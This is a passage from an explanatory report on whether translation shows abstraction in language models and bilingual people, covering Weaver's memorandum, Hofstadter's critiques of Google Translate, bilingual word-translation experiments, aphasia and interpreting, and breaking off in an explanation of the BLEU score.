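# Does translation show abstraction? How to judge it in language models and in people

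## The claim that translating shows abstraction, and the rival explanation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can translate between dozens of languages. They can also turn a contract into plain English, or a news report into something a six-year-old could follow. Some people take this as evidence that the models represent ideas separately from any wording. Others reply that the models have only learned which wording goes with which. A similar doubt applies to people, because a language learner can produce a correct foreign sentence by rote.

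The word "idiom" causes some confusion here because it has two senses. It can mean a fixed expression whose meaning does not follow from its words, such as "stealing my thunder". The heise online article *Google integrates AI into Translate and expands learning tool* gives the literal German as "stiehlt mir den Donner", but a German would say "mir die Show stehlen". People also use "idiom" for a whole manner of speaking, such as legal, technical or childlike wording, which linguists call "register". A model that moves a thought from legal register into childlike register changes the wording but not the language, so the question about concepts arises there too.

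### How a language model produces a translation

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its numerical settings to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To write, the model picks a probable word, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Developers usually train a chatbot further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, but it still writes one word at a time.

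Translation fits into the same procedure. Let x be an English sentence together with a request for French, and let y₁, y₂, … yₙ be the words of a French version. The model's probability for the whole version is then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is one next-word prediction, and the formula doesn't specify how the model computes it. So the common remark that a model "only predicts the next word" is true of its output, but it doesn't help us decide whether something like a concept plays a part in producing that output.

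A language model processes text in layers, which are successive stages of arithmetic. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an internal state, for every piece of the text, using the lists from the layer before. If a model does hold content separately from its wording, it does so in these states. For example, the state after an English sentence about a hungry dog might closely match the state after its French translation.

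The training text also contains a good deal of parallel text, meaning text that appears together with its translation, such as treaties, subtitles and bilingual websites. The dispute is largely about how much of a model's ability to translate comes from these pairs.

### The argument and its weak premise

The argument that translating shows abstraction has two premises.

1. When the system translates a sentence, or restates it in another register, the wording changes and the content stays the same.
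2. Only something in the system that does not depend on wording could keep the content the same while the wording changes.
3. So the system holds the content in a form that does not depend on wording. It has abstracted.

The first premise should require only near sameness of meaning. Chen (2023), in *Trust, understanding, and machine translation*, requires only that a translation be grammatical and convey the source's meaning sufficiently well, and notes that linguists often find strict sameness of meaning only in simple cases, even in the work of human translators. Read this way, the premise is true of a great deal of machine output. But bilingual readers judge sameness of meaning by comparing the two texts, and they would reach the same verdict if the second text had come from a file of stored translations. The argument that translating shows abstraction therefore depends on the second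 premise.

The rival account denies that translating shows abstraction. A program trained on many thousands of examples of "good morning" beside "bonjour" will give "bonjour" a high probability when someone asks for the French, and it needs no concept of mornings or greetings to do so. If it also learns such links for words, phrases and sentence patterns, and can combine them, it can translate sentences that nobody has written before. In this report, direct mapping means translating by learned links from forms in one language to forms in another, with no shared concept in between. On this account, the content stays the same only because the human translators who wrote the parallel text preserved it. By contrast, in concept-mediated translation, the system goes from the first wording to a shared concept and then to the second wording.

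Direct mapping is usually compared to speaking by rote. A traveller might learn from a phrasebook to ask in Hungarian where the station is. The traveller can say the sentence correctly but cannot tell which word means "station", ask where the hospital is, or understand a reply in Hungarian.

The traveller analogy shows that a correct sentence is weak evidence of command of a language, but it fits language models poorly. The traveller has the concept of a station and knows what the sentence is for, but can't link that concept to the separate Hungarian words. The charge against the language model is much stronger: that it has no such concept in any language. John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, comes closer to that charge. The traveller also has a fixed stock of sentences, whereas a model translates new ones. Applied to models, the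 analogy therefore has to refer to rote learning of patterns, and patterns can be very general. If any wording of the same content leads to the same internal state, and that state can lead to any other wording, then "direct mapping" is another name for a concept. Direct mapping is a distinct explanation only if the links stay tied to particular forms in particular pairs of languages.

Speaking a second language can also be far from rote. In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes writing letters of condolence in Italian, which he had spoken with his children for thirty years. He reports that he was thinking in Italian as he wrote, and that the words would have come out very differently if he had written in English and used a translation program. This is one person's account of his own mind, but it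 suggests that beginners and people with thirty years of practice may differ in whether they translate through concepts.

### Weaver's code and Weaver's basement

Both pictures go back to Warren Weaver and the beginnings of machine translation. In March 1947 Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to Norbert Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to ask whether a computer might translate. He suggested that an article in Russian was really written in English, "but it has been coded in some strange symbols". Wiener thought the idea premature because the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague and their connotations too wide. In July 1949 Weaver still set out his ideas in a memorandum, *Translation* (1949), which went to some 30 acquaintances. *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (Hutchins, 1999) calls it probably the most influential publication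 of the field's early days.

Weaver's main evidence was a wartime story. A mathematician wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish and enciphered it as a column of five-digit numbers. A colleague who knew no Turkish, and did not know the message was in Turkish, worked on it overnight. He produced a string of letters and said the attempt had apparently failed. The string was the original message and only had to be properly divided into words and lightly corrected.

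This is a purer case than the phrasebook traveller, because the decoder produced the right text without understanding any of it or even recognising that it was right. Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, which are matters of form alone. The story is limited as evidence about translation, because the original message and the decoded text were both in Turkish, so no content passed from one language to another.

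Weaver also saw that a word-for-word code would fail on words with several meanings. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a reader who sees only that word cannot tell which. (The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel later based a famous objection to machine translation on this kind of ambiguity.) If the reader can also see N words on either side, the meaning becomes clear for a large enough N. One could try to store every phrase of 2N + 1 words with its translation, but Weaver called the number of such phrases horrifying. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words and N = 5, there are 2,000¹¹ possible strings, or about 2 × 10³⁶. Most are gibberish, but even a tiny fraction would be too many to store. Memorising alone therefore cannot explain good translation in context. A successful translator must generalise somehow, but it is an open question whether it generalises over forms or over contents.

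His most hopeful suggestion was, in effect, concept-mediated translation, though he did not use that term. He imagined people living in tall closed towers, who struggle to communicate by shouting to one another but can talk easily when they go down to a great open basement that all the towers share. Perhaps, he wrote, the way to translate from Chinese to Arabic is to descend to this common base, "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language", and come up again in the other tower.

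Weaver treated decoding as a special case of using what all languages have in common, not as a rival to it. This view has some merit. A program that matched two languages without any parallel text would have to rely on regularities that both share, and some of those presumably exist because speakers of both languages talk about the same world. Whether such a regularity counts as a "concept" is still disputed.

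### Hofstadter's case against Google Translate

Nearly seventy years later, Hofstadter (2018) argued in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* that the statistics in the best-known translation program of the day "merely relate words to other words, not to ideas". Google Translate had by then moved to neural networks, which the press called "deep". Hofstadter pointed out that "deep" refers to the number of layers, perhaps 12 where older networks had two or three, and implies nothing about depth of thought.

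He tested this with a remark about a couple in whose house everything comes in pairs: his car and her car, his towels and her towels, his library and hers. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so "his car" and "her car" are both "sa voiture". Google Translate gave "sa voiture et sa voiture", and lost the contrast between the towels too. A French writer would add "à lui" and "à elle" to keep it. The failure is good evidence about how that system handled that sentence, since linking "his" and "her" to their usual French forms would produce exactly this output, whereas a translator who had pictured the couple would have noticed that the contrast was lost.

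Another of Hofstadter's tests is harder to interpret. A Chinese memoir contains five characters that look like "south", "book", "room", "go" and "walk", which Google Translate rendered as "South study walking". Hofstadter did not know the phrase either, as he recounts in the part of his essay reprinted as *South Study Walking* (2018). He saw that the literal reading made no sense in context, searched for the characters online, and learned that they named an aide to the emperor under the Qing dynasty. In *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), the sinologist Victor Mair translated the phrase as "the emperor's literary aide", after confirming his suspicion in a dictionary of official titles. But a dictionary pairs phrases with their translations, so a program with that entry in its training text could have produced the right phrase by direct mapping alone. A larger dictionary would not supply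 Hofstadter's first step, noticing that the obvious reading could not be correct.

Hofstadter contrasted the machine's method with his own. He reads the text and lets its ideas bring related ideas to mind until they form a mostly unconscious "halo" of scenarios. He looks for what a speaker of the other language would naturally say about such a situation only after that halo has formed. He thought machines could in principle come to do the same, and he called the view that silicon is the wrong material for meaning "facile nonsense". He was criticizing that particular technology, and he expected that much larger databases would not fix its problems.

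The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit answered within days, in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018). He argued that complaining that a program merely processes text is like complaining that an aeroplane does not flap its wings, and that what matters is whether the translation is any good. He called the halo a maddeningly vague description of how Hofstadter *thinks* he translates, and asked for proof that there is no other way to translate well. He added that he could translate a passage about war without having been in one. A commenter objected that the telling question is how intelligent the translator is, where intelligence means making analogies, being sensitive to patterns and having fluid concepts. Shallit asked what would count as a testable sign of "fluid concepts".

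Shallit is surely right when it comes to choosing a translation program, but whether translating shows abstraction depends on how the translation was produced, which a good translation does not reveal. His demand for testable criteria still applies, to people as well as programs, because a person's report about their own largely unconscious halo is not much of a test.

Under Mair's post, a doctoral student in language processing who signed as Yuval made a more technical objection. Yuval wrote that Google's engineers had aimed at the meaning of full sentences when they designed the newer system, and that Hofstadter's explanations of particular errors could only be guesswork. The engineers' aim counts against the claim that nobody was trying to get past words and phrases, but it doesn't settle whether they succeeded. Another commenter, Philipp Angermeyer, attributed differences in quality between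 languages partly to the amount of parallel text available. Such differences would probably appear whether a system mapped text directly or worked through concepts, because a language with little parallel text usually has little text of any kind online.

In August 2022, Hofstadter made up a paragraph of nonsense that looked like Swedish and gave it to Google Translate, DeepL and the Chinese service Baidu. He describes the test in *Wacky Jabber*, an essay in the magazine Inference. All three returned serious-sounding English without indicating that the original was meaningless. Hofstadter stressed how much the three versions differed, but they agreed on one of his invented words, "gnålfritt", which they translated as "free of whining", "whine-free" and "whining-free", probably because "gnål" is a real Swedish word for nagging or whining. The test shows that these programs had no working check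 for nonsense. It is weaker evidence about how they handled meaningful sentences, because their makers had built them to return a translation whatever the input.

### What has changed since 2018

Newer systems have replaced the ones Hofstadter tested. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that the service began in 2006 with statistics on how often words and short phrases occur, switched to neural networks in 2016, and now uses Google's Gemini models. Google added Gemini to the service's text translation in December 2025 to improve how it handles idioms and slang, at first in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 languages. In 2016, the computer scientist Ernest Davis began collecting simple sentences that translation programs get wrong. In *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (2023), he reported that the programs had improved steadily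 but still made many errors.

In 2025 the Conference on Machine Translation had professional annotators judge entries for 15 language pairs, on texts chosen partly for their difficulty. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 pairs, and that the human translations reached the top group in only six. The systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialist terms and grammatical gender. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest in which language models drafted a series of candidate translations, each refining the last, then compared them in pairs and voted for the best.

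Hofstadter has partly changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes a June 2023 interview in which he spoke of his core beliefs collapsing and listed better machine translation among the causes. In early July, he was still scathing about GPT-4's prose, according to The Decoder's report on his views (2023).

Translation scores alone don't decide between the two accounts. Better translations could mean that programs can translate well without ideas, contrary to the forecast, or that programs now have something like ideas. Scores can even favour closeness of form. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave translations people had written from scratch an average rank of 13.3, and machine translations that people had corrected an average rank of 1.3. The judge may favour polished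 text, or it may penalise versions less when they keep close to the structure of the source. The paper leaves both explanations open.

### Three strengths of abstraction

"It has abstracted" can mean at least three things, and much of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

The weakest form of abstraction is a shared internal code, in which the same content puts the system into matching internal states, whatever the wording. Engineers once built such codes by hand. Chen describes one, the Semantico-syntactic Abstraction Language, with more than 1,000 elements arranged in a hierarchy. The word "table", for instance, maps to the more abstract "supporting surface". A program that translates through this code uses a representation that belongs to neither language, but few people would say the program understands what a table is.

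A stronger claim is that the system uses the code for new tasks, however they are worded. Suppose someone tells it in Finnish that a bridge is closed and later asks in Portuguese for a route across town. If the route avoids the bridge, the system has used the information for more than restating it. This is abstraction in the full sense, which requires the code to affect later answers, not just be present in the internal states.

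Understanding is a still stronger claim, and the standard for it depends on one's theory of meaning. Chen distinguishes three theories. On an internalist theory, to understand is to map words onto the right inner structures. A referential theory requires a connection to things in the world and to truth. On a pragmatist theory, using language correctly is enough. Chen rejects the pragmatist theory, largely because researchers who see a chatbot pass a test of intelligence tend to blame the test. This is a weak argument, since it only describes how researchers react. But Chen's practical conclusion, that one has to trace a program's inner workings, still holds for the narrower question of abstraction, because direct mapping and concept-mediated translation differ in what happens between input and output.

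If its second premise were true, the argument from translation would establish the shared code. It would take further evidence to show that the code is used in new tasks, and still more to show understanding.

### What each account predicts

There is some reason to expect a shared code in a system with many languages, because learning separate links for every pair would be very wasteful. Google Translate covers almost 250 languages, and Yao counts more than 60,000 possible pairs, most of which can have little parallel text to learn from. But a system could also save effort by going through English wording. It would then use two direct mappings in a row, with English words in place of the concept, and its translations could look much like those of a system with a shared code.

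A system may also use both routes. Neither a person nor a machine needs to use a concept to translate "thank you", the phrase people most often translate with Google's service. The same system might handle an unfamiliar metaphor differently. It might also work through concepts between French and Spanish but rely on memorised phrases in a language it has barely learned. Its results would then vary with the sentence and the language pair, so the predictions below are best applied to the particular items in a test, not to a system as a whole.

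| Test | If the system uses direct mapping | If the system uses concept-mediated translation |
|---|---|---|
| Time how bilingual people translate, and record their errors | Speed depends on how familiar the word pair is and how alike the two forms look; meaning has little effect | Changes in meaning, such as grouping words by topic, affect translating much as they affect naming a picture |
| Check which translations the system has already seen | Quality drops sharply for passages and language pairs without parallel text | Quality largely survives, provided the system has learned each language well |
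| Give it idioms, ambiguous words and new figures of speech | Familiar expressions come out right; new ones come out literally | New expressions come out in a form that suits the situation, and the choice changes when the context does |
| Teach a fact in one language and ask for it in another | The fact stays in the first language unless the system translates the question back | The fact is available in any language the system has learned well |
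| Read and swap internal states | States follow the wording; a swapped state brings the words of its own language with it | States match across languages in some layers; a swapped state changes the content and leaves the output language alone |
| Compare separately trained models, and bilingual brains | Any likeness comes from shared text or similar word forms | The same contents stand in similar relations to one another, even where the languages differ |

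## Set the human standard: how bilingual people translate

Humans seem to translate in more than one way, although people who ask whether a language model translates "as humans do" tend to assume there is only one. The evidence comes from psychologists, who have timed bilingual people on single words since the 1980s. People seem to go through a concept for most of the words they know reasonably well. They also have direct links between words, which matter more for beginners and in some tasks. Researchers still dispute how much each route contributes.

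Much of this research compares translating with naming pictures. An English speaker who sees a drawing of a donkey and has to say "burro" must recognise the animal before finding the Spanish word, so naming a picture involves a concept. In 1984 Mary Potter and her colleagues reasoned that someone who translated "donkey" through a direct link between the two words would skip that step and answer sooner. Their volunteers took about as long to translate words as to name pictures, whether they were fluent in their second language or still learning it at school. Four years later Kroll and Curley tested people at an earlier stage of learning and found that they translated faster than they named pictures. Learners seemed to start with direct links and move on to concepts.

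### Two word stores and one concept store

Kroll and Stewart (1994), in *Category interference in translation and picture naming*, turned this idea into the revised hierarchical model, which is still the framework for most of the research. The model has one store for words of the first language (L1), another for words of the second language (L2), and a third for concepts, which both languages share. Links connect all three stores, and the model's main claims are about how strong each link is and how practice changes it.

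An English speaker who starts learning Spanish as an adult already has a strong link between the word "donkey" and the concept of a donkey. The learner picks up "burro" from a vocabulary list or a teacher's explanation by attaching it to "donkey", and at first has to think of "donkey" to know what "burro" means. Each time, this strengthens the link from "burro" to "donkey". The reverse link is used much less and stays weak. With practice, the learner also links "burro" directly to the concept and relies less and less on "donkey" to understand it, although the link from "burro" to "donkey" remains.

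The two directions of translation therefore differ. A learner translating "burro" into "donkey" can use the strong link between the words, so the answer should come quickly and the word's meaning should hardly affect it. In the other direction, "donkey" brings the concept to mind at once and the direct link to "burro" is weak, so the learner goes through the concept. That should take longer, and anything that disrupts the retrieval of meanings should also disrupt the translation. The two directions should become more alike as the learner's second language improves.

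So on this model the same person uses direct mapping one way and concept-mediated translation the other way.

### The category experiments

Kroll and Stewart's main evidence came from three experiments with lists of items, drawn either from a single category, such as animals, or from a mix of categories. People named pictures more slowly in the single-category lists. The usual explanation is that thinking of a donkey also activates related concepts, such as horse, cow and mule, so after several animals many of their names are active and choosing the right one takes longer. Psychologists call this slowdown category interference. It disappeared in one of the experiments, where people alternated between naming pictures and reading words aloud.

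In the last experiment, fluent Dutch–English bilinguals translated words from both kinds of list. Grouping the words by category slowed translation from Dutch, their first language, into English, but not from English into Dutch, which was also the faster direction. Kroll and Stewart concluded that the volunteers used concepts to translate into English, but went directly from word to word when translating into Dutch.

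The slowdown is good evidence that translation in the first direction uses concepts, because it also occurs with pictures. The evidence for the other half of the conclusion is weaker because it is the absence of a slowdown, which may only mean that faster responses leave less time for competing words to build up. The volunteers were fluent, so if Kroll and Stewart were right, long practice does not eliminate the direct route.

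A different method gave the same asymmetry. In *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation*, Sholl and colleagues (1995) had English–Spanish bilinguals name pictures, then translate words, some of which stood for things they had just named. Naming a picture made it easier to translate the matching word from L1 to L2 but had no effect from L2 to L1. If translating from L2 to L1 had used the concept, the earlier practice with that concept should have helped there too.

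### Evidence that both directions use meaning

Other laboratories soon found that meaning also affects translation from L2 to L1, where the model predicted no effect. De Groot and colleagues (1994), in *Forward and Backward Word Translation by Bilinguals*, reported such an effect and generally small differences between the directions. The differences were larger for some subsets of words, particularly those whose translations do not look or sound like the original.

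La Heij, Hooglander and colleagues (1996) challenged the revised hierarchical model most directly, in *Nonverbal Context Effects in Forward and Backward Word Translation*. They adapted the Stroop test, in which people find it hard to name the colour of the ink when the letters spell a different colour. In four experiments, people translated words shown with a colour or a picture that they could ignore. Because the colour or picture contained no words, it could affect translation only through its meaning. The model implies that this effect should be larger from L1 to L2 than from L2 to L1, but it was at least as large from L2 to L1, and if anything larger.

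This design improves on comparing different kinds of words because it can keep the word to translate the same and change only its surroundings. La Heij and colleagues proposed that people translate largely through concepts in both directions, and that a first-language word brings its concept to mind more easily than a second-language word does. On their view, a difference in speed between the directions reflects this difference in ease and need not mean that people switch to another route.

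According to the model, people also rely more on concepts as their second language improves. De Groot and Poot (1997) tested this in *Word translation at three levels of proficiency in a second language* with three groups of 20 Dutch speakers who differed in how well they knew English. Everyone translated one set of words into English and a matched set into Dutch. The words varied independently in how common they were, whether their Dutch and English forms resembled each other, and how easily they called up a mental image. "Donkey", for example, is easier to picture than "justice", but this should not affect translation if people use only a direct link between the two word forms. Imageability affected translation similarly in all three groups and in both directions. De Groot and Poot concluded that concept mediation is universal in word translation, "at least beyond the initial stages of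 L2 fluency".

That qualification matters because the evidence for the direct route is strongest in the initial stages. Using imageability also has a weakness. Words that are easy to picture tend to have one obvious translation, while abstract words often have several, so learners may form stronger word-to-word links for the picturable ones. The experiments with colours and pictures avoid this problem. Together, the results make it unlikely that people who know a language moderately well translate into their first language without accessing the concept.

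### Should psychologists drop the model?

In *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, Brysbaert and Duyck (2010) proposed abandoning the model because of accumulated evidence against it, and they raised five objections. There was little evidence that people store the words of each language separately, or that they can search one language without activating the other. Links that let a word activate its translation would probably hinder reading, since the translation would compete with the word on the page. Second-language words seemed to have stronger links to their meanings than the model allowed. And some parts of a word's meaning appeared to be specific to its language, whereas the model had a single shared store of meanings. They preferred to extend computer models of reading in one language to cover two.

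Kroll, Van Hell, Tokowicz and Green replied in the same issue of the journal, accepting that fifteen years of findings called for revisions. But they argued that the model was meant to explain how learners connect new words to meanings and how their learning history affects this, which models of word recognition could not do on their own. In *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps*, Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck (2010) counted citations and found that researchers had used the model to guide work on recognising words as often as work on producing them, so it seemed fair to judge it on recognition.

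Much of this exchange concerns reading and has little bearing on translation. A person could keep all words in one store and still translate either way. The complaint about the strength of second-language links is relevant, and the critics are more convincing on it for anyone past the beginner stage. They also argue that meaning is partly specific to each language. If "casa" and "house" only partly share a meaning, then the "shared concept" in concept-mediated translation is only an overlap, and people have to adjust for the difference when they move from it to a word. Wiener made a similar point to Weaver in 1947 about the vague boundaries of words.

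### Recent work on late and intermediate learners

Newer experiments have mostly added conditions under which one route or the other shows up. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical pathway from L2 to L1 activation in intermediate proficient bilinguals*, looked for the direct route in Mandarin speakers with intermediate English. The volunteers saw pairs of English words, with no Chinese, and checked them for two vowels in a row. In some pairs, the Chinese translations shared a character, as the words for "turkey" and "train" share their first. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed a response to the shared character about 200 milliseconds after a word appeared, but relatedness in meaning made a difference only at around 400. So the Chinese word seems to have become active before the meaning did. Because the task was designed to limit attention to meaning, this is evidence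 that intermediate learners have a direct route, but not that they usually take it.

Direct links can show up in very fluent people as well. Ferré, Obrador and Demestre (2023), in *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task*, worked with people who had used Catalan and Spanish since early childhood. In one experiment 26 of them saw a Catalan word and then a Spanish one, and decided whether the second translated the first. The pairs that mattered were wrong in one of two ways:

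- "Cavall" (horse) followed by "burro" (donkey) is wrong but close in meaning.
- "Fang" (mud) followed by "burro" is wrong and unrelated in meaning, but the correct translation of "fang" is "barro", which looks like "burro".

People responded more slowly to both kinds of pair than to unrelated pairs. "Fang" looks nothing like "burro", so people could confuse the two only if "barro" had already come to mind.

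In a second experiment, people saw similar pairs but only had to decide whether the second item was a real Spanish word. Closeness in meaning now helped, and the near-miss in form had no effect. Ferré and colleagues concluded that translations come to mind as a by-product of the task. Even the first experiment doesn't establish that people reached the meaning through the other language's word, since someone who understood "fang" directly could think of "barro" afterwards. Earlier recordings of brain activity in bilinguals doing the same kind of task suggest that the meaning does come first.

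Yang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of representational preference on second language lexical access*, asked whether people differ in ways that skill alone doesn't explain. They tested 160 Chinese undergraduates who had around nine years of English. In a quick test, the students saw the name of a playing-card suit next to a suit symbol, which sometimes didn't match, and the researchers recorded whether each student relied on the word or the picture. Then 35 students who favoured words, 35 who favoured pictures and 35 who favoured neither judged whether English and Chinese words were translations of each other. For familiar words, this preference predicted the students' speed better than their knowledge of English did.

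The comparison is shaky because the analysis coded the three groups as 1, 2 and 3, as though they were points on a scale. A simpler, more useful result concerns ten English words that similar students had rated as unfamiliar and that the volunteers learned just before the test. All three groups judged these words faster from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese. The revised hierarchical model implies the reverse, especially for new words. But the volunteers had studied each new word with its Chinese translation and a picture, so they could have linked it to a concept from the start. People who learn from a vocabulary list alone might well show a different pattern.

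How someone learned a word may therefore matter as much as how well they know the language. This would help explain why experiments on "beginners" disagree so often.

### Patients who translate when they cannot speak

Cases of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, seem to offer a cleaner test because such damage can separate abilities that normally go together. In the best-known report, Paradis, Goldblum and Abidi (1982) described two bilingual patients with a very odd pattern of symptoms. *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia* (Sajid, Friston and colleagues, 2020) retells one of the cases. A.D., a 48-year-old nun who spoke French and Arabic, injured the left side of her brain in a moped accident in Morocco. At first she could not speak at all, then she had a few words of Arabic. Later, in a French hospital, she could speak spontaneously and name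 pictures in one of her languages one day, but could not use the other. The next day this was reversed.

Throughout this period she understood both languages and could repeat words in both. Yet on any given day she could speak only one of them and translate only into the other. Neurologists call this paradoxical translation.

David Green proposed that both of A.D.'s languages were intact and that she had lost some of her control over them. The alternative explanation is that she had a word-to-word route that still worked after the route from thought to word had failed. A bilingual person naming a picture in Arabic has to suppress the French name, and one translating a French word into Arabic has to avoid simply repeating it. Green suggested that these two kinds of suppression draw on separate resources, each of which can run low and recover. On a day when A.D. could not suppress French while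 naming pictures, she would fail to name them in Arabic, but she might still be able to stop herself repeating a French word she had just heard, and so translate it into Arabic.

Sajid, Green and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. Their program named pictures, repeated words and translated words, using 12 concepts, such as "cat" and "newspaper", each with an English and a French word. They then simulated damage by making the program treat its sensory input as less reliable, and it reproduced A.D.'s pattern. The program maps a heard word to a concept, then uses that concept and the chosen language to select the word it speaks. It has no direct links between English and French words. Paradoxical translation can therefore arise in a system that translates only through concepts, which makes A.D.'s case much weaker evidence for direct mapping. The simulation doesn't show that A.D. herself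 translated through concepts, because the researchers gave the program no other way to translate.

Translation without comprehension would be stronger evidence, and there are a few reports of it. In a 1931 report that specialists still cite, Veyrac described a patient who translated instructions without seeming to understand them. If the patient really didn't understand them, this was direct mapping in a person, like the wartime code-breaker's work on the Turkish message. But a patient who translates an instruction and doesn't carry it out may have understood the words without realizing that someone wanted something done. Doctors at the time had no standard tests to tell these possibilities apart, and a handful of old cases is weak evidence.

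Few people have tried to model such cases since. *Computational Models for Bilingual Aphasia* (Chen, Cao and Cheng, 2026) reviewed 42 publications from 2010 to 2025 and found that most of the progress had been on why patients can't find words. Only one study had damaged a simulated speaker to explain problems with both translation and switching between languages.

### Formulas that learners memorise whole

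Single words leave out memorised sentences, which are what people usually mean by learning by rote. Second-language learners use a lot of them. In the 1970s Lily Wong Fillmore followed Spanish-speaking children who were learning English at school in California. A girl she called Nora learned "How do you do dese?" as a single unit and used it for all sorts of questions. Over the following months Nora added words at the end, then changed the verb, until the formula had become a pattern for making new questions.

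Before that happens, a slight change in the situation shows that a learner is relying on a formula. Myles, Mitchell and Hooper reported in 1999 on English schoolchildren learning French, who had all memorised "comment t'appelles-tu?" ("what's your name?"). Asked to find out the name of a boy in a picture, some of them said "comment t'appelles-tu le garçon?", which keeps the "you" and adds "the boy" at the end. Nobody could have told from the original question, which was perfect French, that these children didn't know which part meant "you".

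Like the phrasebook traveller, these children had linked an idea to the whole phrase but had not linked its parts to the parts of the idea. A learner who translates "what's your name?" this way has gone through a concept of sorts, but has also recited by rote. The first section's contrast between direct mapping and concept-mediated translation applies to a particular size of unit, and a person can translate phrases one way and words the other.

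Fluent speakers rely on formulas too. Pawley and Syder argued in 1983 that native speakers sound fluent largely because they know a huge number of ready-made phrases and sentence openings, which spare them from building every clause from scratch. Memorised material in someone's speech is therefore weak evidence of how well they know the language, and it is more informative to see whether they can take a phrase apart when they need to.

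### Do interpreters drop the words?

Professional interpreters ought to be the best human examples of concept-mediated translation, and one influential school holds that they are. Danica Seleskovitch, a conference interpreter who taught in Paris, argued from the 1960s on that good interpreters listen for the sense, let go of the speaker's words almost at once, and then express what they have understood as they would any thought of their own. She called the middle step "deverbalisation". She drew on the notes that interpreters take during long speeches, which mostly remind them of ideas rather than record the wording. Hofstadter's account of his "halo" of scenarios describes much the same process in more detail.

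Seleskovitch made exceptions for names, technical terms and numbers such as "4.7 per cent", which interpreters rightly translate directly. So even the theory of interpreting most strongly based on sense includes some direct mapping.

Other scholars think translators start much closer to the words. In *The Monitor Model Revisited* (2005), Sonja Tirkkonen-Condit argued that translators work literally by default until an internal monitor detects that the result is inadequate. Andrew Chesterman later turned this idea into a testable prediction that translators' versions of a passage should become less literal as they work on it. Researchers can check this with keystroke records, which preserve the first attempts that translators deleted.

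The two views conflict less than they seem to. A translator who writes a literal first draft may still have understood the sentence, since a literal version is often right and is quick to write down. To notice that a literal version is wrong, the translator usually has to know what the original meant. A person may well produce a candidate translation through direct links between the two languages and then check it against the meaning. Written translation leaves time for that check. A simultaneous interpreter, working a few words behind the speaker, has far less time and might either follow the original wording more closely or be forced to abandon it.

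If interpreters drop the wording of what they hear, they should recall it less well straight afterwards than people who only listened. William Isham tested this in 1994, and his paper's subtitle describes the results as "evidence both for and against deverbalization". These mixed results are consistent with different interpreters working in different ways, or with the same interpreter working differently from one sentence to the next.

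### Telling the routes apart in a person

Speed is the easiest sign to measure, but it is easily misread. A person who translates a word faster than they can name a picture has probably skipped the concept. But a fast translation may also go through the concept if long practice has made that route quick, and common words are quick by any route. Comparing the two directions of translation helps less than people once hoped. *Effects of Directionality on Interpreting Performance*, a study of trainee interpreters working between Chinese and English, notes that earlier studies had already refuted the prediction that people translate faster into their first language.

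Interference from meaning is better evidence, especially when the experimenter changes only a picture beside the word. Despite its name, interference can also help. Related meanings slowed the Catalan–Spanish bilinguals in one task and helped them in the other, and in both cases the meanings must have been active. When meaning has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the person may have used a direct link between the words or the experiment may have missed a small delay.

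Errors provide information that speed doesn't. An English speaker who translates "embarrassed" as "embarazada" (pregnant) has chosen a word that looks similar, while one who translates "donkey" as "caballo" (horse) has chosen a word with a related meaning. Talamas, Kroll and Dufour found in 1999 that less fluent learners of Spanish had more trouble rejecting wrong translations that resembled the right word, while more fluent learners had more trouble rejecting ones that were close in meaning. Later experiments found that less fluent learners are sensitive to meaning too, so the shift from form to meaning is probably a matter of degree. The schoolchildren's "comment t'appelles-tu le garçon?" is another kind of error, in which a memorised phrase is reused where it doesn't fit.

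Fluent people make few errors on easy material, so the tester has to choose items on which the two routes would produce different errors. The same is true of a language model. For a model, errors are much more useful than timing, because it does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each piece of a word it writes, however hard the word was to find.

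## Check which translations the system has already seen

We can't learn much about a language model from a good translation until we know what the model read in training. If someone asks for the opening of *Don Quixote* in English, the model may reproduce a published translation, much as the schoolchildren reproduced "comment t'appelles-tu?". Using a passage written last week rules that out, but not direct mapping, which can also handle new sentences. To test for direct mapping, researchers have to control the parallel text in the training data. The cleanest way is to train two models from scratch on the same material, with the translations removed for one of them.

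A model that relies on direct mapping should translate much worse without parallel text in its training data. But parallel text can also help a system that has concepts, just as a vocabulary list helps a learner who knows what a donkey is but has never seen the word "burro". So a large drop in quality could occur in either kind of system, but translation that still works without any parallel text is hard to explain as direct mapping.

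### How BLEU scores a translation

Most of these experiments report a score called BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". It compares a program's output with a reference, which is a translation that a person has written. A script counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the four proportions, then

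BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B penalises outputs shorter than the reference. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the output's.

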